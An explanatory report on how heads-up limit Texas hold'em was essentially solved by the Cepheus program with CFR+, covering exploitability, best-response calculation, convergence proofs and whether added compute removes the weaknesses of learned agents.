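# What the solution of heads-up limit hold'em shows about exploitability and compute

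## What does it mean for a poker strategy to be exploitable, and for a game to be solved?

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a capped number of raises. In January 2015, researchers announced in the journal *Science* that they had essentially solved it. An opponent who knew the whole strategy of their program, Cepheus, and played perfectly against it would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's basic stake) per hand on average. The researchers achieved this by adding a great deal of computation, so the result is a natural test case for whether more computation also removes the weaknesses of agents that learn to play with neural networks.

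### The rules

Before the deal, one player (the dealer) puts in half a big blind and the other puts in a full big blind. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds begins. Three public cards are dealt before the second round, and one more before each of the last two. On their turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Each raise is exactly one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two, and no round allows more than four bets. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in one hand.

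No-limit hold'em uses the same cards but lets players choose their bet sizes, which makes it vastly larger. It has around 10^160 decision points (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*), compared with roughly 10^14 for the limit game.

### Information sets and strategies

A poker player has to act without seeing the opponent's cards. Game theorists model this with the *information set*, which contains all the states of the game that the player to act cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king. The player cannot tell these two states apart, so they form one information set and call for one decision.

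In limit hold'em the information sets are much bigger. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, the extended version of the *Science* article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count 3.16 × 10^17 states but only 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or about a thousand states per set. This ratio is as expected, because once all five public cards are dealt, a player can see seven of the 52 cards, and the opponent may hold any of 990 pairs from the remaining 45.

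A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at every information set. An optimal poker strategy usually has to randomise at some information sets, because a player who bets with every strong hand and never with a weak one tells the opponent exactly when to fold. Chess and other games without hidden information always have an optimal strategy that never randomises.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

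Limit hold'em is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose one player's strategy is fixed, and the opponent knows every probability in it but not the player's cards. The opponent's *best response* is the strategy that wins the most on average against that fixed strategy.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average winnings are the same in every equilibrium, and are called the *value* of the game to that player. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that each player can secure this value whatever the other does. An equilibrium strategy therefore has the best guaranteed average result, and a player who alternates seats and plays one in each cannot lose on average to anybody. This guarantee disappears with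 three or more players, which is why *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) covers only two-player zero-sum games.

*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its best response, and an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Rock-paper-scissors makes a convenient example, with one unit for a win and nothing for a tie. By symmetry the value of the game is zero. Take a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The three constant replies do as follows:

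- Constant paper beats rock (40%), ties with paper and loses to scissors (30%), for a gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 units per game.
- Constant rock beats scissors and loses to paper equally often, and breaks even.
- Constant scissors beats paper (30%) and loses to rock (40%), for a loss of 0.1.

No mixture of rock, paper and scissors can do better than the best single action, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, while someone who plays each action a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply breaks even.

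In the same example, the rock-heavy player wins 0.1 per game on average against an opponent who always plays scissors, while the equilibrium player only breaks even. Exploitability measures how a strategy does in the worst case, not how much it will win from a weak opponent. (In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy can profit from an opponent's mistakes, but it isn't designed to maximize that profit.) Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better.

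Poker needs one refinement, because the two seats are not worth the same. The dealer acts last in every round after the first, which is an advantage, and players alternate seats to even it out. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, accordingly average over both seats. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for an agent's strategies in the two seats, b₂(σ₁) and b₁(σ₂) for the best responses to them, and u₁ and u₂ for the average winnings of the players in seats 1 and 2. Then

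ε(σ) = [ u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) ] / 2

Exploitability is the average of what a best responder wins against the agent from each seat. The value of the game doesn't appear in the formula because one seat's expected gain under optimal play is the other's expected loss, so the two cancel. A researcher can therefore measure how far a strategy is from optimal without knowing what optimal play would earn. Some papers report the sum without halving it, under the name NashConv, so their figures are twice as large for the same strategy.

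### The unit, and what counts as a lot

Winnings and exploitability in limit hold'em are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (the g is for "game", meaning one hand). If the big blind is ten dollars, 1 mbb/g is one cent per hand.

An agent that folds every hand is the easiest reference point. It loses half a big blind as dealer and a whole one in the other seat, an average of three quarters of a big blind per hand, or 750 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues calculated the figures for some other crude agents.

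| Strategy | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Call or raise, 50% each | 2,407 |
| Always raise | 3,698 |

Folding every hand is a hopeless way to play poker, but it limits a player's losses. An agent that puts money in without regard to its cards can lose nearly five times as much. Any strategy with an exploitability above 750 would do better against its worst-case opponent by folding every hand.

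Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. By that standard, an exploitability of several hundred mbb/g is a serious weakness in theory. But Johanson and colleagues think an opponent who did not know an agent's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win the full amount.

### What counts as solving a game

"Solved" had no agreed meaning until *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) defined three senses of the word for two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information.

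A game is *ultra-weakly* solved when someone has established its value from the starting position, meaning the result if both sides play perfectly, even if no one knows a strategy that achieves it. Allis's example is Hex. Hex cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts a player, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what that strategy is.

A game is *weakly* solved when someone has a strategy for both sides that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. A player who has weakly solved tic-tac-toe will never lose, but may draw after an opponent's blunder instead of winning. A game is *strongly* solved when someone has a strategy that secures the value of every legal position, including those that arise only after mistakes, so the player benefits from every error the opponent makes.

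For the last two senses, Allis requires the strategy to run on reasonable resources, by which he means something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because searching the entire game tree would work given unlimited time. Allis considers a game solved once it is at least weakly solved.

The strong sense of "solved" doesn't apply to games with hidden information, as Bowling and colleagues point out, because positions after the first don't have a unique value. The value of a hand partway through depends on what the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how the opponent has been playing. Chance and randomised strategies also make the game's value an average over many hands. This average is a real number that researchers can usually only approximate, so they need to say how close an approximation must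 be to count as a solution.

Bowling and colleagues set a threshold for calling a game solved by imagining a gambler who plays the best response to the program without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so the gambler's average result per hand has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 mbb. One time in twenty, bad luck lowers that average by at least 1.64 standard deviations, or just over 1 mbb. If a strategy's exploitability is below 1 mbb/g, the gambler therefore has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing without a profit, and could not show with 95% confidence that the strategy was less than perfect. Bowling and colleagues call a game *essentially weakly solved* when someone has a strategy below that threshold.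 Cepheus qualifies, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

The 1 mbb/g threshold is a convention. A casino with a thousand tables would reach 61 million hands much sooner than one gambler. But 1 mbb/g is very little compared with the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win, and the rest of this report doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

### Tables and networks

Cepheus stores its strategy in a table, with a separate set of numbers for every information set, except that those differing only by a symmetry of the cards share an entry. The alternative, which Schmid calls an implicit representation, is a function that takes a description of the situation and returns the action probabilities. It is usually a neural network, whose parameters serve all situations. *Deep CFR*, a neural version of the family of algorithms behind Cepheus, was tried on a cut-down hold'em that stops after the second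 betting round. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that this game has over a billion information sets and the network has 98,948 parameters, or about one for every ten thousand information sets. Changing one table entry leaves the others alone, but changing a network's parameters to improve one decision shifts many others too. As a result, the network can play sensibly in situations that never came up in training, and can also go wrong in them without anyone noticing.

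### Two readings of the result

The optimistic argument is that, given enough computation, exploitability in no-limit poker, Go and other large two-player games should fall almost to zero, as it did in limit hold'em. The limit hold'em program learned by playing against itself and became less and less exploitable as its makers gave it more computation. Learned agents in larger games also improve by self-play, and some use direct descendants of the same algorithm. *GPU-CFR* (2026) describes Deep CFR and its successors as replacing the table's entries with neural approximation. On this view, a network is a coarse approximation of the table, and a bigger network with more training is a closer one.

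*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) comes close to the conclusion with a different argument. It describes a single program that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard using learned networks and search, and proves that the program converges to perfect play as computation and network capacity grow. However, the proof assumes that the networks evaluate positions reasonably accurately, and it is a theorem about one design, not an inference from limit hold'em. A looser version of this optimism is older and more widespread. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a common assumption among people who work on AI safety that systems will naturally become robust to adversaries as they grow more capable.

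On the sceptical view, the limit hold'em result is correct but doesn't carry over to other problems. Computation reduced exploitability in limit hold'em because every decision had its own entry, the algorithm went through all the entries repeatedly, and the researchers could calculate an exact best response to measure the exploitability that remained. Where those conditions don't hold, more computation may still make an agent stronger against the opponents it usually meets without reducing its losses against a worst-case opponent.

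An agent can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. Suppose it plays perfectly except in one rare kind of situation, where its mistake loses 10 big blinds. If ordinary opponents reach that situation once in 10,000 hands, the flaw costs the agent 1 mbb/g, which is hard to notice in its results. An opponent who knows about the flaw and can bring about the situation once in 100 hands wins 100 mbb/g, twice the professional's target. Training that concentrates on common situations is unlikely to repair the flaw, and if the game is too large to compute an exact best response, nobody can calculate that the flaw exists.

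FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* takes the sceptical side, chiefly because of successful attacks on superhuman game-playing systems rather than the poker result. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average-case ability. A sceptic about limit hold'em doesn't need to go that far. Learned agents might well become unexploitable one day, but the poker result could still be poor evidence that they will, if the 2015 computation worked by completing a table that can't be completed for any larger game.

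## How was heads-up limit hold'em solved?

Cepheus's strategy came from self-play using CFR+, a variant of the 2007 algorithm *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). The program started with a table that gave every action at an information set the same probability. It then worked out how much better each action would have done, adjusted the table, and repeated this 1,579 times.

Before CFR, researchers solved games of this kind by linear programming. In 2005 that method solved Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game designed for research, with 3.94 million information sets. CFR can handle larger games because its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, while linear programming's grows with the square of that number. By 2012, according to Bowling and colleagues, CFR had solved simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 3.8 × 10^10 information sets. The full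 game has 1.38 × 10^13, more than 300 times as many, even when information sets that differ only by a symmetry of the cards are counted as one.

### Regret matching

CFR is built on *regret matching*, a rule for making the same decision many times, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more they would have earned in total by choosing that action every time. Write vₜ(a) for the value of action a in iteration t, and v̄ₜ for the average value of the mixture of actions that the player actually used. The regret after iteration t is

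Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + vₜ(a) − v̄ₜ

In the next iteration, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignores any action whose regret is negative:

σₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rₜ(a), 0) / (sum of max(Rₜ(b), 0) over all actions b)

If no action has positive regret, the player gives them all the same probability.

Suppose folding is worth 0 big blinds, calling 3 and raising −3. In iteration 1 the player chooses each action a third of the time and earns 0 on average, so the regrets are 0, 3 and −3. Only calling has positive regret, so the player always calls in iteration 2 and earns 3. The regret for calling stays at 3, while the regrets for folding and raising fall to −3 and −9.

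The values can change from one iteration to the next. Even if an adversary picks them, the player's average regret per iteration tends to zero as long as the values stay within a fixed range.

### From one decision to a whole game

CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. In principle, a player could apply regret matching to the whole game by treating each complete plan of play as one action, but there are far too many plans. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 plans that don't randomise. CFR's method works because a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at their information sets. If all the local regrets become small, the overall regret does too.

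Each local copy needs a value for every action. CFR uses the *counterfactual value*, which is what the action would earn on average if the player had done everything possible to reach that information set. To calculate it, CFR takes each state in the information set and multiplies the action's expected winnings there by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that state. It leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets that the player rarely visits. The player can therefore keep improving even in situations it has stopped entering.

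Kuhn poker, the three-card game from the previous section, is small enough to work through by hand. Each player puts in one chip and can bet one more. Player 1 holds the queen and passes, and player 2 bets. Suppose player 2 always bets here with the king, and also bluffs half the time with the jack. Each of the two deals has a probability of 1/6. If player 1 calls, they win two chips against the jack and lose two against the king, so calling has a counterfactual value of

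1/6 × 1/2 × 2 − 1/6 × 1 × 2 = −1/6

Folding loses one chip in either case, so its value is −(1/12 + 1/6) = −1/4. Calling is better by 1/12 of a chip, so player 1's regrets shift towards calling. More frequent calling makes bluffing less profitable for player 2, whose regrets at the information set with the jack then shift away from betting. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs a third of the time, and calling and folding are both worth −2/9 to player 1.

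Self-play therefore finds weaknesses as well as good moves. If one player's strategy has a weakness that the other could exploit, the other player's regret for not exploiting it grows until they do. The first player's regrets then begin to correct the weakness.

### Why low regret leads to an equilibrium

Suppose after many iterations both players have an average regret of at most ε, and player 1 has won an average of ū per game. Then no fixed strategy for player 1 would have won more than ū + ε per game against the sequence of strategies player 2 used. A fixed strategy wins the same amount on average against that sequence as against the average of its strategies, so a best response to player 2's average strategy also wins at most ū + ε per game.

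Player 2 has won −ū per game, so by the same reasoning a best response to player 1's average strategy wins at most −ū + ε. When the two best responses' winnings are added together, ū cancels and leaves at most 2ε. Exploitability is half of that sum, so the exploitability of the average strategies is at most ε. (The average has to give more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to reach the information set in question.)

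The argument does not cover the strategies in the latest iteration. In rock-paper-scissors, two players can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back indefinitely while their average strategies approach playing each move a third of the time. Ordinary CFR therefore stores a running average of the strategies alongside the regrets and returns that average as its solution.

### What CFR+ changed

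Oskari Tammelin, a programmer with no university affiliation, introduced CFR+ in a short technical report, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). He found that it needed less than a tenth as many iterations as CFR in a one-card poker game. The version that solved limit hold'em differed from the usual CFR programs of the time in four ways.

**Negative regrets go back to zero.** Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, call this the most important change. Ordinary regret matching ignores negative regrets when it picks an action but goes on adding to them. CFR+ uses *regret matching+*, which replaces any negative total with zero after each iteration:

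Qₜ(a) = max(Qₜ₋₁(a) + vₜ(a) − v̄ₜ, 0)

The difference matters when a bad action becomes good, which happens often in self-play because the opponent's strategy keeps changing. In the earlier example, suppose raising is worth −3 for three iterations. The opponent then starts folding to most raises, so raising is worth 6 from iteration 4 on. Folding is still worth 0 and calling is still worth 3.

| Iteration | Value of raising | Regret for raising (CFR) | Chance of raising next (CFR) | Stored value for raising (CFR+) | Chance of raising next (CFR+) |
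|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −3 | −9 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | −3 | −15 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | −12 | 0% | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | −9 | 0% | 4.5 | 75% |
| 6 | 6 | −6 | 0% | 5.25 | 100% |
| 7 | 6 | −3 | 0% | 5.25 | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 5.25 | 100% |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 5.25 | 100% |

Under both rules the player always calls in iteration 4, so raising would have earned 3 more. CFR+ adds this 3 to a total of zero, and the player raises half the time in iteration 5. CFR adds it to a total of −15, so the player doesn't raise until iteration 10. CFR's delay also grows with the number of iterations in which raising was bad. If there had been 1,000 of them, the player would need 2,000 good iterations before raising again under CFR, but still only one under CFR+.

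Tammelin and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They compared each rule both with a single fixed action and with an alternative that may switch actions a limited number of times. Against an alternative that switches just once, the total regret of ordinary regret matching can grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so its average regret may never fall to zero, whereas the average regret of regret matching+ always does. They present this as only a partial explanation of why CFR+ is so fast.

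**The players take turns.** The original CFR updates both players at once, each against the other's previous strategy. CFR+ updates one player, then updates the other against the new strategy. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that this routinely makes the algorithm ten to a hundred times faster, for reasons that are still largely unknown. The usual explanation, that the second player benefits from seeing the opponent's new strategy early, can't account for all of the speedup. In a family of two-by-two games, Li and Huang gave the second player the same information as a one-off forecast, without adding it to the stored regrets, and this version ended 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium than the alternating one.

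CFR+ updates the whole game in every iteration, whereas most CFR programs for large games saved time by sampling, which means updating only a random part of the game in each iteration. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* that the resets and the heavier weight on later iterations don't seem to help when a program samples. Updating the whole game also means that CFR+ recalculates rare situations exactly as often as common ones.

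**CFR+ gives later iterations more weight.** CFR weights all iterations equally in its average strategy, while CFR+ weights iteration t in proportion to t. After 1,000 iterations, the first one makes up 1/1,000 of CFR's average but only about 1/500,000 of CFR+'s. In Rhode Island hold'em, Tammelin and colleagues found that regret matching+ alone outperformed ordinary CFR and that adding the weighting improved it further. The same weighting made ordinary CFR worse.

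### CFR and CFR+ in small games

Tammelin and colleagues also compared the algorithms in games other than poker. One was a skewed version of matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if both choose heads, wins 4 if both choose tails, and loses 2 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two-thirds of the time. The others were ten games in which each player picks one of 1,000 actions and the payoffs are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.

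| Game | Target exploitability | CFR iterations | CFR+ iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed matching pennies | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random 1,000 × 1,000 games | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random 1,000 × 1,000 games | 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| Random 1,000 × 1,000 games | 0.000001 | – | 4,836 |

CFR+ reaches the first target about ten times sooner in matching pennies and six times sooner in the random games. Its advantage grows with the precision required. To cut exploitability by another factor of ten in the random games, CFR+ needs four times as many iterations, while CFR needs at least twenty times as many. This made CFR+ well suited to limit hold'em, where the target exploitability was very low and each iteration took a great deal of computation.

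### The computation

Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on a cluster of 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a one-terabyte disk. They split the game after the second betting round. There are 63 ways for the betting to reach that point and 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards, which makes 110,565 separate subgames. They divided these among 199 of the computers and used the last one for the first two rounds.

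In each iteration, the central node sent the other nodes the probability that each player would reach each subgame with each pair of private cards. The other nodes loaded their subgames from disk, updated every regret, and sent back the counterfactual values the central node needed for its own update. Within an iteration, the subgames don't otherwise depend on each other, so the nodes exchanged only a few gigabytes. The table was far too large for the nodes' memory, but after compression it took up 10.9 terabytes on their disks.

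An iteration took 61 minutes on average, with each core updating nearly 800,000 information sets per second. The full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days and would have taken a single core 900 years.

Following the theory, the program also computed an average strategy, but this turned out to be unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues measured the average strategy and found it more exploitable than the strategy from the latest iteration, so they discarded the average, and Cepheus plays the latest strategy. Tammelin and colleagues had already found that CFR+'s latest strategy approached an equilibrium in Rhode Island hold'em, while CFR's did not. The low-regret argument applies only to average strategies, so the claim that Cepheus is nearly unexploitable depends on measuring its exploitability directly.

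### Exploitability against compute

Bowling and colleagues plotted the latest strategy's exploitability after each iteration against the computing time used so far. Both axes are logarithmic, with computing time running from 0.1 to 1,000 CPU-years and exploitability from 1 to 10,000 mbb/g. The curve falls to 0.986 mbb/g at 900 CPU-years, where it ends. Their text gives only this last value. The other values can be read from the graph, but too roughly to fit a precise law relating exploitability to compute.

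Only the number of iterations changes along this curve. Each iteration takes about 0.57 core-years (900 divided by 1,579), and even the first covers the entire game, with a separate table entry for every information set. The curve is therefore evidence of how exploitability changes as a program with a complete table keeps running. It can't show how exploitability would have changed if the researchers had started with a table that was too small and used the extra computing power to enlarge it, which is closer to training a bigger neural network.

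### Faster successors

CFR+ can converge slowly when one action is far worse than the others. Brown and Sandholm give an example with three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the player chooses each action a third of the time and averages −333,333, which leaves the first two actions with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. Each later iteration changes these nearly equal regrets by at most 1, so CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action. A variant that weights iteration t by t in both the regrets and the average takes 970.

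Their *discounted CFR* is a more moderate version of this idea. After each iteration t, it shrinks everything it has accumulated so far:

- It multiplies positive regrets by t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1), which is 1/2 after the first iteration and 1,000/1,001 after the hundredth.
- It halves negative regrets.
- It multiplies the running total for the average strategy by (t / (t + 1))².

The halving keeps a bad action's regret from falling indefinitely. In the example where raising was bad for 1,000 iterations, discounted CFR would need two good iterations before the player raised again, nearly as few as CFR+. Brown and Sandholm tested discounted CFR on four late-stage situations from no-limit hold'em, allowing only a few bet sizes, and its results were usually two or three times better than those of CFR+. The two methods did about equally well in the card game Goofspiel.

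Later variants discount more heavily or add a forecast. Predictive CFR+, from 2021, uses the last iteration's values to predict the next one's and adjusts the strategy in advance. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024), in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, modified discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ to drop early iterations from the average much faster. At iteration 100 of 1,000, discounted CFR keeps 98% of its running total, while their version keeps about 75%. Over ten test games, their predictive version ended with an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower, on average, than the best earlier method. Games such as a tiny version of Battleship, where exploitability kept falling exponentially, raised that average considerably. For large poker games, Zhang and colleagues recommend discounted CFR with their schedule.

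In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, to rewrite the code of CFR+ repeatedly and keep the versions that reached the lowest exploitability. The best version beat every existing variant they tried in 15 of 18 small games. Its most important feature was that it left the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average. Tammelin's 2014 report had already included an adjustable delay of this kind.

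*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictive CFR+ usually works better with its forecast cut in half. This version performs about as well as the leading methods on 15 games and, unlike most of them, is proven to converge quickly in one-shot games when the players take turns updating their strategies.

Graphics processors have also made each iteration faster. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations. The resulting program ran up to 10,000 times faster on a graphics processor than the standard research implementations did on a CPU.

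Few of these comparisons used games close to the size of limit hold'em. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on one Apple M2 processor with 16 GB of memory, while the uncompressed table for limit hold'em is 262 terabytes. The newer algorithms need fewer or shorter sweeps to reach a given exploitability, but like CFR+ they need an entry for every information set in the game they solve.

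## How do we know that the solution is almost unexploitable?

Bowling and colleagues know how exploitable Cepheus is because they calculated how much a perfect opponent would win against it. They could not have learned this from the theorem that CFR+ converges to an equilibrium, because the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a game of this size and a run of this length.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

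Tammelin and colleagues proved that if both players use the weighted average strategies from T iterations of CFR+, neither can gain more than

2(|I₁| + |I₂|) L √k / √T

by switching to something else. Here |I₁| and |I₂| are the numbers of information sets at which each player acts, L is the difference between the best and worst possible results of a hand, and k is the largest number of actions at any information set.

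Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets in total, counting those that differ only by a symmetry of the cards as one. A player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds, so L is 48, and there are never more than three actions. After 1,579 iterations the bound is therefore

2 × 1.38 × 10^13 × 48 × √3 / √1,579 ≈ 5.8 × 10^13 big blinds per hand

That is a guarantee against losing more than 58 trillion big blinds in a game where nobody can lose more than 24. The bound would fall to a thousandth of a big blind after about 5.3 × 10^36 iterations, which would take 6 × 10^32 years at Cepheus's speed of 61 minutes each. (The proof actually limits the two players' combined gains, so exploitability averaged over both seats is at most half the bound. This cuts the number of iterations to a quarter, which is no help.)

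The bound is so loose because it adds up the worst-case regret at every information set. It assumes that the full 48 big blinds are at stake in each one, including those that require a particular combination of seven cards and come up once in billions of hands. The bound is also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Brown and Sandholm note that the best known bound for CFR+ is twice that for ordinary CFR, although CFR+ is usually much faster.

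### A gap in the original proof

For three years, the published proof of this bound also contained a mistake. The previous section's argument that low regret leads to an equilibrium requires player 1's average winnings ū to cancel player 2's average losses. They cancel if both players' regrets are computed from the same pairs of strategies. In CFR+, the players take turns updating their strategies, so player 1's regrets are computed against player 2's old strategy, while player 2's are computed against player 1's new one. The two averages can then differ.

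*Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) reproduces an example by the researchers who spotted the problem. Two players each pick 0 or 1. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if both pick 1, and otherwise nothing changes hands. Player 2 can avoid any loss by always picking 0. Suppose both players pick 0 in the first round, both pick 1 in the second, and keep alternating. Player 1 has no regret, because they pick 1 whenever player 2 does. Player 2's regret is calculated against player 1's next choice, which is 0 whenever player 2 picks 1, so player 2 has no regret either. But player 2's average strategy is to pick 1 half the time, and an opponent who always picked 1 would win half a unit per game on average.

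Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a term for how much player 1's winnings change with each update. In the example, player 1 keeps switching from 1 to 0 while player 2 is still playing 1. Each switch lowers player 1's winnings by one unit, and the new term accounts exactly for the missing half unit. They then showed that CFR and CFR+ never make such a switch, because an update never lowers a player's expected winnings against the strategy it responds to. This restores the original bound, though still only for the average strategy.

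### Why the last strategy needed checking

Cepheus plays the strategy from its last iteration, which neither version of the proof covers. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proves that CFR's successive strategies can diverge in rock-paper-scissors, and reports that CFR+'s did too when both players updated simultaneously.

Taking turns doesn't always solve the problem. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested regret matching+ on a game with three actions per player and payoffs between −4 and 3. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both players mix all three actions. After 100,000 iterations, the amounts each player could gain by deviating from their latest strategy still added up to around 0.1, whether the players updated together or in turn. The same fraction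 of the payoff range in limit hold'em would be an exploitability of a few hundred mbb/g.

Cai and colleagues proved that the last strategy of regret matching+ converges, but only for games with a *strict* equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. A player who randomises must be indifferent between several actions, so a strict equilibrium can't involve randomising. The result therefore doesn't apply to poker, where players need to randomise.

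More recent proofs cover modified algorithms. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the last strategy of their half-forecast method converges to an equilibrium when the players take turns updating, but they also found a game in which the method fails if the players update together. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves convergence for a variant that takes two steps per iteration and prevents the overall size of its stored regrets from shrinking. Both results are for games in which each player makes a single choice, and neither explains why the last strategy of CFR+ did so well in limit hold'em.

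The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which Cepheus's programmers couldn't use. To compress the table enough to fit on their disks, they multiplied each value by a scaling factor and dropped everything after the decimal point. Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven scaling factors in Rhode Island hold'em, and with four of them the program failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

A best-response calculation avoids all of these difficulties because it computes how much a perfect opponent would win against the finished table. If rounding, a programming error or a failure to converge had left the strategy exploitable, the opponent's winnings would show it.

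### Calculating an exact best response

Finding a best response is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because one of the two strategies is already fixed. The calculation takes a single pass through the game, working backwards from the end of the hand. At each of the responder's information sets, it weights the opponent's possible hands by how likely the opponent was to play them this way, then selects the action that earns the most on average. In the Kuhn poker example from the previous section, calling with the queen was worth −1/6 and folding −1/4, so the best response always calls.

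Even a single pass through all the states of limit hold'em used to be impractical. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10^17 states, somewhat more than Bowling and colleagues later did. A computer that examined three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues published a method that uses four improvements to reach the same answer as a full pass much faster.

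The most important change was to walk through the *public tree*, which branches only on the bets and the public cards. The standard method considers each of the responder's possible hands separately, and each time it looks up how likely the opponent is to have reached this point with each hand the opponent could hold. These probabilities don't depend on the responder's hand, because the opponent can't see it. The new method therefore looks them up once and uses them for all the responder's possible hands, of which there can be 1,326.

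The program carries a list of the opponent's probabilities down the tree, with one entry for each hand the opponent might hold. On the way back up, it returns a list of values, with one entry for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder acts, the program keeps the value of the best action for each hand. Where the opponent acts or new cards appear, it adds the values from the branches. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

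Next, Johanson and colleagues sped up the comparison of final hands. Once all five public cards are on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards, so comparing every pair with every other takes more than a million steps. They instead sorted the hands from weakest to strongest and moved up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger.

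These totals include some impossible hands, because the two players can't hold the same card. The program subtracts the opponent's hands that contain the responder's first card and those that contain the second. The hand that contains both cards is subtracted twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is identical to that of the slow comparison, and this step runs 7.7 times faster.

The third improvement uses the symmetry between suits. Before any public cards appear, the ace and king of hearts are worth the same as the ace and king of spades. The program evaluates one case from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies the result by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy being tested treats equivalent hands identically, which Cepheus does because they share a table entry.

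Finally, the program splits the work into independent parts. The first betting round can end without a fold in seven ways, and 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards can follow each one. That makes 12,285 subgames for each seat and 24,570 in total. Each subgame took about 4.5 minutes, so one processor would have needed 76 days for all of them. With 72 processors, the whole calculation took just over a day.

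The ten-year estimate assumes a speed of three billion states per second, which is more than one state per clock cycle on the 2.1 GHz processors that later solved the game. The real saving is therefore larger than the difference between 76 days and ten years. The check also takes much less computation than the solution, since 76 processor-days is about a third of what a single iteration of CFR+ later used.

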